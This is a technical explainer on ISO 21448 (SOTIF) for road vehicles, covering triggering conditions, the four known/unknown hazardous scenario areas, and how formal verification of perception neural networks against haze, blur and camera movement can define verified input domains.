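# Triggering conditions, unknown unsafe scenarios and formally verified input domains under ISO 21448

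## What are triggering conditions, the four scenario areas and a verified input domain?

ISO 21448 is the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. For example, a car may brake for an obstacle that is not there, although its camera is intact and its software runs as written. ISO (2022) published the first edition in June 2022, replacing a preliminary specification from 2019. The standard applies to functions that use complex sensors and algorithms to perceive their surroundings, from emergency braking to full automation. It also carries some legal weight. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) note in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448,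 and that a German ordinance accepts compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

Formal verification of neural networks comes from computer science. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a stated property of a network for every input in a stated set, including inputs that no camera has ever recorded. Such a proof could help with the work under ISO 21448, much of which concerns driving scenarios that no engineer has thought of, because it does not require a list of scenarios. How much it helps depends on how ISO 21448 defines an unknown scenario and on exactly what the verifier has proved.

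### Functional safety and SOTIF

The older road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262, deals with functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers random hardware faults, such as a failed memory cell, and systematic faults, such as a programming error. According to the introduction to ISO 21448, it assumes that the intended function is safe and that danger comes from departures from it. SOTIF addresses cases where that assumption fails. It is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are either a poor specification of the function or technology that cannot perform well enough.

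A car may brake hard on an open motorway because a neural network in its emergency braking system has labelled a road sign "vehicle". If a memory fault corrupted the network's weights, or a programmer swapped the two labels in the code, the case falls under ISO 26262. If the chip and the code worked correctly but the trained network still mislabels the sign, it falls under ISO 21448. ISO concedes that bad training could also be classed as a systematic fault, but it separates the two because functional insufficiencies call for different measures. This is an argument from convenience, but a fair one, because code review will not find the sign that the network gets wrong.

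A low rating for faults under ISO 26262 is no evidence about a component's SOTIF. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception module rated QM ("quality management", meaning ordinary quality processes are enough) can still fail to identify road objects under particular conditions without any hardware fault.

ISO 21448 also excludes some matters, including cybersecurity threats. Researchers who study the robustness of neural networks often assume an attacker who deliberately alters an image, and such attacks are therefore out of scope. The standard does cover a lack of robustness to ordinary variations in sensor input. ISO lists this among the causes of hazardous behaviour and remarks that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

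### From triggering condition to harm

ISO uses the misread road sign to illustrate the term *triggering condition*. Each link in this causal chain has its own name, and a verifier of the network works on only one of them.

A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, together with the actions and events that shape it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In the example, it is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification rather than the sign itself, since the car may have passed many signs of the same type without incident. The circumstance might be low sun behind the sign, or a bend that puts the sign straight ahead at the height of a car's rear, but these are guesses because ISO does not specify it. Several conditions can also build up gradually and together set off the reaction. Until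 the effect is established, ISO calls the condition a *potential* triggering condition. Misuse can also be a triggering condition, for instance when a driver switches on a motorway function in town.

The condition activates a *functional insufficiency*, here the classifier's low accuracy on such images. The insufficiency has no effect until a condition activates it, and low sun is a triggering condition only for a car with an insufficiency that it activates. When the insufficiency belongs to a single element of the system, such as the network, its activation results in an *output insufficiency*, here the label "vehicle" on the image of a sign.

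An output insufficiency may not affect braking. If the system brakes on the camera label alone, the network has what ISO calls a single-point functional insufficiency; if a radar has to err as well, the insufficiency is a multiple-point one. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) find ISO's model too coarse in how it treats the duration of errors. Missing an obstacle in one camera frame causes, at worst, a moment without braking, which harder braking afterwards can make up for, but missing it throughout the approach can lead to a collision. They therefore propose describing hazardous errors as patterns over time, such as the total duration of missed detections while the car approaches an obstacle.

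*Hazardous behaviour* is the first link at the level of the whole vehicle. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) apply the standard to the emergency-braking case. The false detection leads to unintended braking, which can cause a rear-end collision or a fall inside the vehicle. Such a collision is neither generally controllable nor generally harmless, so the behaviour is relevant to SOTIF and the developer has to investigate it further.

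A hazard leads to *harm* only if the scenario also contains other circumstances, such as a car close behind. The hazard and those circumstances together make a hazardous event, and people get hurt if nobody brings it under control. In this vocabulary, harm means injury to people and excludes damage to property.

The circumstances that trigger the braking may well occur together with those that make it dangerous. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, report that ISO requires developers to account for this statistical dependence when arguing that the dangerous situation is rare. Fog, for example, can spoil the image of the sign and also hide the brake lights from the driver behind. Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would then underestimate the risk.

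ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on it. Putze and colleagues traced the terms through the standard and found that any attempt to reconstruct the missing definition from its diagrams is circular. They instead start from harm, defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard. This changes nothing for a full emergency stop on a motorway, which is clearly hazardous, but it matters for borderline cases such as a light tap on the brakes for a fifth of a second. A developer has to set a threshold, for example a certain deceleration, and classify scenarios by it.

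### Two kinds of functional insufficiency

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) paraphrases the two kinds of functional insufficiency as incomplete requirements and technical limitations. ISO's terms are *insufficiency of specification* and *performance insufficiency*.

ISO illustrates an insufficiency of specification with an uncommon road sign that is missing from the specification, so the system cannot process it appropriately. Another example is an adaptive cruise control whose developers specified the following distance incompletely, so the car does not keep a safe distance from the one in front. ISO's examples of performance insufficiency are a sensor's limited perception range, limited computing performance and limited actuation.

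An object detector's short range can be an insufficiency of either specification or performance, so insufficiencies are harder to sort than the examples suggest. Czarnecki and Kuwajima count the range as an insufficiency of specification if the developers chose it badly for the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is specified to function. Suppose that the speeds in the ODD call for a range of 150 metres. If the requirement is 80 metres and the sensor meets it, the specification is insufficient, but if the requirement is 150 metres and the sensor reaches only 80 in rain, the performance is insufficient.

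The boundary between insufficient specification and insufficient performance is even less clear for a trained network, because the training images partly replace a written specification. A workable rule is to check the developers' written list of signs. The specification is insufficient if the list omits the uncommon sign, and the performance is insufficient if the sign is listed but the network mislabels it. This distinction affects what a proof can establish, because a verifier has to take the written requirement as given.

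### The four scenario areas

Either kind of insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given time in the life of a system. ISO also classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not hazardous, which gives four areas. A hazardous scenario is one that causes hazardous behaviour.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

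Many engineers say "safe" and "unsafe" instead. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses those words for the 2019 specification, and describes the approach as original because it explicitly treats scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe. "Known" is less clear-cut than it looks, and a proof makes it somewhat harder to apply.

A scenario can move from one area to another. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, stress that the classification depends on the system as much as on the scenario. A sign against low sun may be in area 2 for one car and in area 1 for another whose network labels it correctly, and retraining the network can change the area for the same car. Scenarios also move as people learn about them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system that follows a draft of the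 standard, describes how this usually happens. Testers look for unknown hazardous scenarios during validation, and each one they find becomes known, which moves it from area 3 to area 2. The discovery does not itself make the car safer, but it allows the developers to address the hazard.

Reichenbächer and colleagues report the aims that clause 4.2.2 of ISO 21448 sets for the areas. Developers have to evaluate whether the risk from area 2 is acceptable. They then have to modify the function to lower the probability that known hazardous scenarios cause hazardous behaviour, and lower the corresponding probability for unknown scenarios through a suitable verification and validation strategy. Developers evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly, but they have to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Betschinske and colleagues list exploration of real-world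 scenarios and long-term fleet tests among the methods that ISO recommends for unknown scenarios.

The ultimate goal under ISO 21448 is an argument that the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safety measures, is sufficiently low. Papers often summarise this as "minimise area 3", as Birkemeyer and colleagues do, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* likewise describes a method that reduces the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk is left. This summary is useful but slightly wrong, because the size of an area in clause 4.2.2, according to Reichenbächer and colleagues, represents the number of scenarios in it and not their risk. Risk also depends on how often the scenarios occur and how severe their consequences are. One common scenario may account for most of the risk, and removing a billion scenarios from area 3 would not reduce the risk if none of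 them ever happens on a road.

Birkemeyer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 offers 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no method or metric for the size of the set of hazardous scenarios, either as a number of scenarios or as a probability of encountering them. Anyone who claims that a technique "shrinks the unknown unsafe area" therefore has to supply their own measure of that area.

The 2022 definitions of all these terms still apply, but their wording may change. ISO is preparing a second edition to replace the 2022 text, according to its project page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*. Work began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists the study of a working draft as begun on 3 July 2026.

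### What a verifier proves

A neural network that classifies images is a mathematical function. It takes pixel intensities as input, computes a score for each class and returns the label with the highest score. It is deterministic after training, so a question such as "does the label change if someone alters this pixel?" has a definite answer. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), whose second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods, starts from this view. Statistical tests can demonstrate that a network keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving this requires formal analysis.

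The analysis needs the network in mathematical form, a set of inputs, and a property that the outputs must have for every input in the set. The property that verifiers of image classifiers check most often is *local robustness*. Let x be an image, ε (epsilon) a small number called the radius, and x′ any other image of the same size. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε:  label(x′) = label(x).

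The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest difference at any single pixel, so the condition covers every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. All pixels can change at once and independently. Other distance measures and other sets are possible. ISO/IEC give the example of a car image that must keep its label under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. The formula requires only that the label stay the same, so if the network mislabels x, a proof of robustness shows that it mislabels the whole neighbourhood.

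A simple case shows how a proof can cover infinitely many images. Let the network be a single weighted sum, s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where a positive s means "no vehicle". The most harmful change within the radius ε moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, so the lowest value of s in the neighbourhood is s(x) − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), as long as no pixel reaches the black or white end of the scale. If s(x) = 0.5, ε = 2/255 and the absolute weights add up to 40, the lowest value is about 0.19. Because this is positive, every image in the neighbourhood gets the label "no vehicle". If the absolute weights add up to 80, the lowest value is about −0.13, and the image that produces it is an actual image in the neighbourhood that gets the label "vehicle".

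Real networks stack many such sums, with switches between them that pass positive values and block negative ones. The number of switch settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so an exact search for the worst image can require too much computation. Verifiers then often compute a lower bound on the true minimum, which takes less work. A positive bound is still a proof, but a negative one may mean either that a bad image exists or only that the bound is too pessimistic.

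Under ISO/IEC 24029-2, the verifier returns one of three results. It can return a *proof* that the property holds on the whole set, a *counterexample* (an input in the set that violates the property), or an *inconclusive* result, for instance because time ran out. ISO/IEC acknowledge that formal methods can scale poorly, and with large networks an inconclusive result is a serious possibility.

### Domain and verified domain

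ISO/IEC define a *domain* as a "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". In their example of a face-capture system, the domain is faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70 per cent of the face visible, seen from within a certain range of angles. Such a domain describes where the network is meant to work, and nothing needs to have been proved about it. It is similar to the ODD, but it describes the network's inputs rather than driving conditions.

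A *verified domain* is the set of inputs for which somebody has proved a specific property of a specific network. The proof no longer applies once the network is retrained. How the verified domain relates to the intended one depends on the kind of property. ISO/IEC distinguish local robustness, which concerns inputs close to one sample image, from global robustness, which must hold over all possible inputs. Global properties are practical where each input number has its own meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, because engineers can specify the valid range of each quantity. Individual pixels have no such meaning, so developers mostly use local robustness for images. According to ISO/IEC, this guarantee holds around the given sample and does not extend to other samples in the dataset.

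Car makers still have a reason to care about partial guarantees. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser-based car detection, notes that ISO/PAS 8800, a companion document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, considers the case in which an AI system meets its safety requirements only in part of the input space. The paper concludes that a SOTIF analysis must establish the conditions under which a performance target is met. A verified domain would define such a part of the input space with mathematical precision, but in terms of pixels rather than weather and road.

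### A running example

This invented example builds on ISO's misread road sign. An emergency braking system cuts 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images, called crops, out of its camera picture. A neural network labels each crop "vehicle" or "no vehicle", and the car may brake if a crop labelled "vehicle" shows something close ahead. The network's input is a list of 4,096 numbers, one per pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

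The developers have recorded 1,000 crops of road signs on test drives. Assume that the network correctly labels all of them "no vehicle". To find out whether small disturbances of the image could make the network label a sign "vehicle", the developers use a verifier to check local robustness around each crop with a radius of 2/255. An ordinary digital camera stores brightness in 256 steps, so this radius lets every pixel become up to two steps lighter or darker, which the eye would hardly notice.

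Although the change is small, testing could never cover every possible image. Each pixel can take five values (unchanged, or one or two steps up or down), which makes 5^4,096 different images around a single crop, or about 10^2,863. The verifier analyses them all together, along with every brightness value in between, and returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result for each of the 1,000 crops. The example's verified domain consists of the neighbourhoods for which it returned a proof.

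## Can triggering conditions be written as input sets that a verifier can check?

A triggering condition such as low sun is part of a driving scenario, but a verifier works on lists of pixel values. Before the verifier can prove anything about low sun, engineers have to specify which lists of pixel values a camera could produce when the sun is low. For uniform haze, they can do this with a one-line formula. It is much harder to see what the formula would be for dense traffic, the condition that a team at Bosch discovered in real driving data.

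### From a scenario to pixels

Let g(s, w) be the image that the network receives in scenario s under the sensor variation w. The scenario fixes the situation on the road: the sign, its distance, the height of the sun, the density of the haze. The variation is whatever can differ between two pictures of the same situation, such as pixel noise, exposure or a speck of dirt on the lens. If W(s) is the set of variations that can occur in s, and D is the verified domain, then the proof covers s only if

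g(s, w) ∈ D  for every w in W(s).

If a crop from the test drive lies outside D, this condition fails and the proof does not cover the scenario. A crop inside D does not establish the condition, because the next picture of the same sign, with slightly different noise, may fall outside.

Nobody has the true g. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, treat the camera as a function of the system's state and of environmental factors such as lighting and weather, but this function has no closed-form description. They replace it with a *perception surrogate*, a trained image generator that a verifier can analyse. The guarantee then holds for the real system only to the extent that the surrogate matches the real camera. ISO calls the scene that a vehicle perceives an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially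 erroneous projection of ground truth", and lists the windscreen's optical properties among the factors that can affect a camera. A model that renders every sign as if seen through perfect glass is therefore slightly wrong in every scenario. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, concluded that real-world tests remain pivotal because sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. Image generators have improved since then, but the objection still applies to any formula for haze or blur, because each formula is itself a small model of the camera.

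Time is also missing. A scenario lasts for seconds, and a camera that takes 30 frames per second delivers 120 images during a four-second approach to a sign. The condition above has to hold for all 120, and a proof of local robustness around one of them does not cover the other 119. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a road test at 10 miles per hour in which a person partly hid a stop sign. The perception system began with high confidence, then its confidence reversed and its output became inconsistent over time, which led to an unsafe condition. A proof about one of the early frames could have been valid without ruling out this later failure.

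Requiring a correct label in every frame can also be too strict, because a single wrong frame may not affect the braking. Akinwande and colleagues avoid both problems by verifying the whole loop. The surrogate renders an image from the current state, the controller sets the braking level, the equations of motion give the next state, and the cycle repeats. The verifier then tries to prove that no such sequence enters an unsafe state. On a greyscale emergency-braking benchmark, they resolved the whole state space, where an earlier verifier had left 38 per cent unresolved. On the colour version they resolved over 80 per cent. "Resolved" means that the procedure either proved a cell of the state space safe or found an unsafe trajectory in it, so a resolved cell may be unsafe. The analysis also lets the lighting change freely from one step to the next, including flicker that no road produces.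 This makes safety harder to prove but does not invalidate a proof. A larger limitation is that the surrogate was trained on simulated camera images.

A proof about a single network covers only an early part of the causal chain that leads to the vehicle's behaviour. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* treats its results for a laser-based detector as results about one element, not as a classification of scenarios, because tracking, sensor fusion and motion planning lie between the detector and the vehicle's behaviour.

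### How engineers find triggering conditions

Engineers have to identify a triggering condition before they can encode it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a typical process in which engineers define the ODD, identify conditions that could impair performance in it, and derive scenarios and then concrete test cases from those conditions. Much of this work relies on expert judgement. ISO 21448 lists scenario factors to start from and suggests methods of analysis, such as working backwards from a failure to its possible causes.

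Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, translate each potential triggering condition suggested by experts into limits on measurable quantities. Using a British specification, they define "heavy snow" as visibility of at most 500 metres, an illuminance between 1 and 2,000 lux, and road friction reduced by a factor of 0.8. At night the illuminance has to be below 1 lux, and where two limits conflict the tool applies the more restrictive one. Engineers then simulate the function with and without the condition. A drop in performance confirms it as a triggering condition, and the runs also indicate the threshold at which it starts to affect performance.

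*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes an AI system that writes candidate scenarios for a simulator to run. A scenario counts as a triggering condition if the vehicle violates a safety constraint at any point in the run. This is looser than ISO's definition, in which a triggering condition is a specific condition within a scenario. A failed run shows that something in the scenario caused the violation, but an engineer still has to identify the condition before anyone can encode it as an input set.

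Expert lists and simulations both depend on what people or their tools come up with. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) tried to use recorded data to find the gaps. They used lidar (laser scanning) data, mostly from European motorways, and a neural network that detected vehicles in it. Two experts drew a diagram, called a Bayesian network, of what makes the system miss a vehicle. Another object may hide the vehicle, the edge of the view may cut it off, or reflections may interfere, while weather affects detection through the road surface and the light. Each variable in the network has a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it, and the team filled in these tables from 80 per cent of the data.

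They used the remaining 20 per cent to look for unexpected outcomes. For each object, they computed how often the training data contained an outcome at least as improbable as the one observed. If more than 5 per cent of the objects in a scene fell among the rarest 5 per cent, the method flagged the scene for the experts. It flagged about 3.7 per cent of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to review. In the run they examined for missed vehicles, the experts could not explain 29 of the flagged scenes and saw a possible new condition in 33. Dense traffic and unusual vehicle dimensions came up 20 times each, vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) 11 times and cars loaded on a trailer 5 times. Eight of the suggestions were errors in the labels.

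The team then added three of the candidates to the diagram, one at a time, and repeated the test. Adding traffic density reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25 per cent for missed vehicles and about 50 per cent for hidden ones, and the experts accepted it as a new triggering condition. Adding vehicle activity raised the number by 29 per cent, so they rejected it. Adding the distinction between motorway and town lowered the number by only 4 per cent. They called that result inconclusive, which is reasonable because the data held 199,645 motorway points and only 863 urban ones.

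This result is useful but weaker than the word "discovery" suggests. A drop in surprising scenes shows that the enlarged diagram fits the data better, but Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a missing third variable could explain the effect. They also say they cannot argue that the list is complete. A missed lidar detection is an output insufficiency, so by ISO's definition traffic density remains a *potential* triggering condition until somebody shows that it contributes to hazardous behaviour.

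These findings are awkward for a verifier because engineers can most easily encode conditions that alter an existing image in a regular way, and road friction and dense traffic do not. Road friction does not appear in the image at all. Dense traffic appears as other cars, which can be arranged in countless ways, and no regular adjustment of the existing pixels will turn an empty road into a full one.

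### Haze as a line segment

The simplest encoding is a ball, meaning the neighbourhood of radius 2/255 around a recorded image of a sign. It requires no knowledge of the triggering condition. A ball describes sensor noise fairly well, but weather changes the pixels a lot and in an orderly way.

For uniform haze, a standard approximation is

x′ = (1 − a)x + a·c,  with a between 0 and 0.3.

Here x is the recorded crop, c is the grey of the haze and a is its density. As a grows, every pixel moves the same fraction of the way towards c. The hazed versions of one sign therefore form a line segment in the 4,096-dimensional space of possible crops. The segment starts at the clear crop and ends 30 per cent of the way to a plain grey rectangle.

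The segment leaves the ball almost immediately. A pixel with value xᵢ changes by a·|c − xᵢ|. If the haze is light grey (c = 0.8) and the darkest pixel of the crop is 0.1, the largest change is 0.7a. This reaches the ball's radius of 2/255 (about 0.0078) when a is about 0.011, less than 4 per cent of the way along the segment. At a = 0.3, the dark pixel has risen by 0.21, or about 54 brightness steps, which is 27 times the radius. Even if the developers proved local robustness for all 1,000 signs, they would therefore still know almost nothing about the effect of haze.

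Enlarging the ball to a radius of 0.21 would cover the whole segment, but the ball would also contain every image in which each pixel's value changes independently by up to 54 steps in either direction. Some of those images would show a faint car over the sign, and the verifier would very likely find a counterexample that haze could not produce. Fourteen balls of radius 2/255, centred on successively hazier versions of the crop, would work better. Together they cover the segment, but each sign then needs 14 proofs.

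It is easier to give the verifier the segment itself. For the single weighted sum s(x) used earlier, the score of the hazed image is

s(x′) = (1 − a)·s(x) + a·s(c),

where s(c) is the score of the plain grey rectangle. This is a straight line in a, so its lowest value lies at one end. If the clear sign scores 0.5 and the grey rectangle −0.4, the score at a = 0.3 is 0.35 − 0.12 = 0.23. It is still positive, and two evaluations have proved the label "no vehicle" for every density in between. In a real network with switches, the score along the segment is a chain of straight pieces with a kink wherever a switch flips. Its lowest value must lie at a kink or at an end. A tester who tries 30 densities can miss a narrow dip between two of them, whereas a verifier that accounts for every kink cannot.

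The set can grow without becoming much harder to describe. To let the haze vary from c = 0.7 to c = 0.9, we can write b for the product a·c. The formula becomes x′ = (1 − a)x + b, with b between 0.7a and 0.9a, and the segment widens into a flat triangle. Adding up to 2/255 of noise at every pixel thickens the triangle slightly. All these constraints are linear, the form that verifiers accept.

The uniform formula only approximates real haze, where the trees behind a sign fade more than the sign because they are further away, and the camera may adjust its exposure. The formula is probably tolerable for a flat sign that fills most of the crop, but it would not be for a whole street scene.

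### DeepCert and the traffic signs

*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) puts this haze formula into a verifier and tries it on road signs. It starts with a correctly classified image and searches for the haze density at which the label changes, repeatedly halving the interval until it is very narrow. It can check each density quickly by testing a single hazed image, or use the verifier Marabou to prove that the label stays the same for all densities from zero up to that one.

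The tool also has formulas for blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and for contrast, which makes bright parts brighter and dark parts darker. Both are harder to encode. The contrast formula, for instance, divides by 1 − a and clips values to the range 0 to 1, so the images no longer lie on a straight line.

The team trained six networks on seven classes of German speed-limit signs, in colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The proofs covered haze on the two smallest networks, 1A and 1B, whose accuracies on clear images were 82 and 85 per cent. The best network reached 99 per cent, but there the team relied on tests. For 30 images of 70 km/h signs, they compared the smallest haze density that changes the label with the smallest pixel radius that does. Three of the images show how little the two measures have to do with each other:

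| Image | Pixel radius, 1A | Pixel radius, 1B | Haze density, 1A | Haze density, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

On image 4, network 1B withstands three times as much pixel change as 1A but less haze. On image 114, the two networks have equal pixel radii, but 1A withstands twice as much haze. A developer who used pixel radius to pick the network that better withstands haze would be choosing more or less at random.

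On all 30 images the proof gave the same haze density as the test, so the proofs added little beyond confirming that the feared dip between tested densities did not occur. Paterson and colleagues do not claim that proof and test will always agree, and 30 images on two small networks could not support such a claim.

The class "50 km/h" appeared almost immune to haze because the networks also labelled a completely uniform image "50 km/h". At full density the sign is invisible, so a proof that the label stays the same would confirm undesirable behaviour. The upper limit of 0.3 in the haze example is therefore a safety requirement in its own right. Somebody has to decide up to what density the car must still read the sign, because the verifier cannot determine that limit.

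### Blur and camera movement in 2025 and 2026

Later work has moved towards real products and more complicated physics. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses brightness between 50 and 150 per cent of the original, along with vertical motion blur, and reports verification times under a second, but other recent results are less encouraging.

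Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, verified part of a system that detects wildfires from aircraft with infrared cameras. It is an industrial network with a physical model from the sensor's manufacturer, which a car maker would also want. A distant fire is nearly a point, and the optics smear it over 5 by 5 pixels. The smear differs slightly from one unit to the next. The manufacturer's formula for it contains operations that verifiers do not support, so the team trained a small neural network to imitate the formula and placed that network in front of the detector. The combined network takes four numbers as input: the two coordinates of the fire within its pixel, the amount of blur and the intensity. The property to prove is that, for a given background image, the detector's score stays above the alarm threshold throughout a box of values for those four numbers.

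The verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved this for 548 backgrounds, found counterexamples for 212 and reached the limit of four hours per background on 1,251. These results add up to 2,011 backgrounds, although the description of the set-up gives 1,698. Most queries remained undecided, even with four inputs and a detector of only about 92,000 parameters.

The team also tested a simpler property, whether a brighter fire could ever lower the deployed detector's confidence. Brightening adds a growing multiple of a fixed pattern to a fixed background, so the images form a line segment, as with haze. The verifier decided all 2,011 queries within five minutes each. In 877 of them (44 per cent), a brighter fire did lower the confidence.

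Refaeli and colleagues tested the imitation of the blur formula on held-out data, where its error was below the sensor's noise. They have not yet verified the imitation, so a proof about the combined network depends on an approximation that has only been tested.

For road signs, the most relevant recent work deals with the camera's position. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, start from the fact that two views of a flat object differ by a *homography*, a transformation that keeps straight lines straight but allows for perspective. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel in column u of the new image takes its content from column

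u₀ = x_c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ)

of the old one, where f is the focal length and x_c the central column. As ψ grows, the place from which a pixel takes its value wanders across the sign, and the pixel may turn from black to white to grey. The set of images is now a curve that bends sharply through the 4,096 dimensions. Durand and colleagues enclose each pixel's path between straight bounds. To be sure that the path never crosses them, they calculate the fastest rate at which the pixel can change. Between two sampled angles it can then stray only so far. An ordinary verifier can take it from there.

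The team could not certify any case for the traffic-sign networks of the annual verification competition, for turns of up to 5 degrees or shifts of up to one metre along any axis. This does not prove that the networks fail on every sign, because the verifier timed out 178 times and the linear bounds include some images that no camera movement produces. On a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, the method certified 16 per cent of the images for shifts of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of one degree. Its developers had not trained it for robustness, so a network trained for robustness may do better. For handwritten digits, the certified share fell as the sideways turn grew, from 76 per cent at one degree to 25 per cent at five degrees and zero at ten.

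The method assumes a flat, unobstructed object and a lens with known distortion. Road signs meet these assumptions better than almost anything else on the road, but pedestrians do not meet them.

### Sets that a model learns from examples

Where no formula exists, a neural network can learn one from pictures. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, collected pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other, for instance the same room under different lamps. They trained a generator g that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered image. The learned set is

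S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

so the ball is back, but it now lies in the space of z, where a small step can mean a large and realistic change of lighting.

This set may omit the images that matter. Wong and Kolter therefore measure how close it comes to real altered images that were not in the generator's training data. They call it a *necessary subset* property with error δ if S(x) contains an image at a distance of less than δ from the real one. They also prove that, for the type of generator they use (a conditional variational autoencoder), the error is bounded by the quantity that training minimises. For artificially corrupted small photographs, the measured error was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error, which is their example of a distance, it corresponds to about 0.07 per pixel, or nine times the 2/255 radius in the running example. A proof over S(x) would thus hold for images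 near the real ones, but only near in this looser sense. Developers could close the gap by padding the learned set with a pixel ball, but the ball would have to be large, and the measured error guarantees nothing about images outside the test set.

The numbers in z are also hard to interpret. Many surrogates are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random noise into images. As Akinwande and colleagues point out, a range of noise values does not correspond to a clear range of conditions. An engineer who has a proof for z between −0.08 and 0.08 cannot tell an assessor whether the proof covers dusk. The noise also makes the set too large. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) found that, for the same states, a GAN surrogate spread the pixels far more widely than the camera does. This made the computed range of vehicle states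 between 2 and 637 times larger than with a generator that has no noise. However, that generator produces exactly one image for each state, so it cannot represent different weather.

Akinwande and colleagues take an intermediate approach and train their generator with inputs that are physical quantities, such as light intensity, each within an interval. Of the learned encodings, this one comes closest to what ISO 21448 needs, because the verified set is a box of conditions that an engineer can compare with the ODD line by line. The generator also produces images from the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, whereas a haze proof concerns hazy versions of the 1,000 recorded sign images.

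### Attacks and ordinary disturbances

The pixel ball comes from research on attacks that change an image imperceptibly to make a network misclassify it. ISO 21448 leaves such attacks to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so they are not triggering conditions, although ordinary variations in sensor input can be. The same pixel change can therefore be in scope if dirt on the lens produces it, but not if someone computes it to cause an error. Similarly, ordinary graffiti on a sign is part of the driving environment, but a pattern designed to make the network detect a vehicle is an attack, even if both lead to the same wrong label.

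This mismatch does not weaken a proof, because a label that holds for every image in the ball holds for both accidental and malicious changes. A counterexample is harder to use. The verifier selects it from about 10^2,863 possible images because its label changes, and it may require a noise pattern that no sensor would produce in the lifetime of the fleet. To use it under ISO 21448, an engineer has to show that a real scenario and real sensor variation lead to that image, or to one close enough to get the same label.

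Parametric sets make it much easier to link a counterexample to a physical condition. A counterexample from the haze segment has a specific density, such as a = 0.22, so a test driver can wait for similar haze. Refaeli and colleagues trace their counterexamples to particular background textures and fire configurations, and use these findings to guide retraining. Because many verification queries still time out, this link to physical conditions seems a better reason for a car maker to prefer parametric sets than the proofs themselves.

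### Conditions that nobody has thought of

A triggering condition such as haze can be written as a formula only after someone has thought of it. The Bosch experts' first diagram omitted traffic density, so a verifier working from that diagram could not have checked it. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues say that the real world contains infinitely many triggering conditions and that engineers cannot cover them by hand. Learned sets loosen this restriction only slightly. Wong and Kolter report meaningful variations beyond those in their training data, including blends of known corruptions, but someone still had to collect images of those corruptions.

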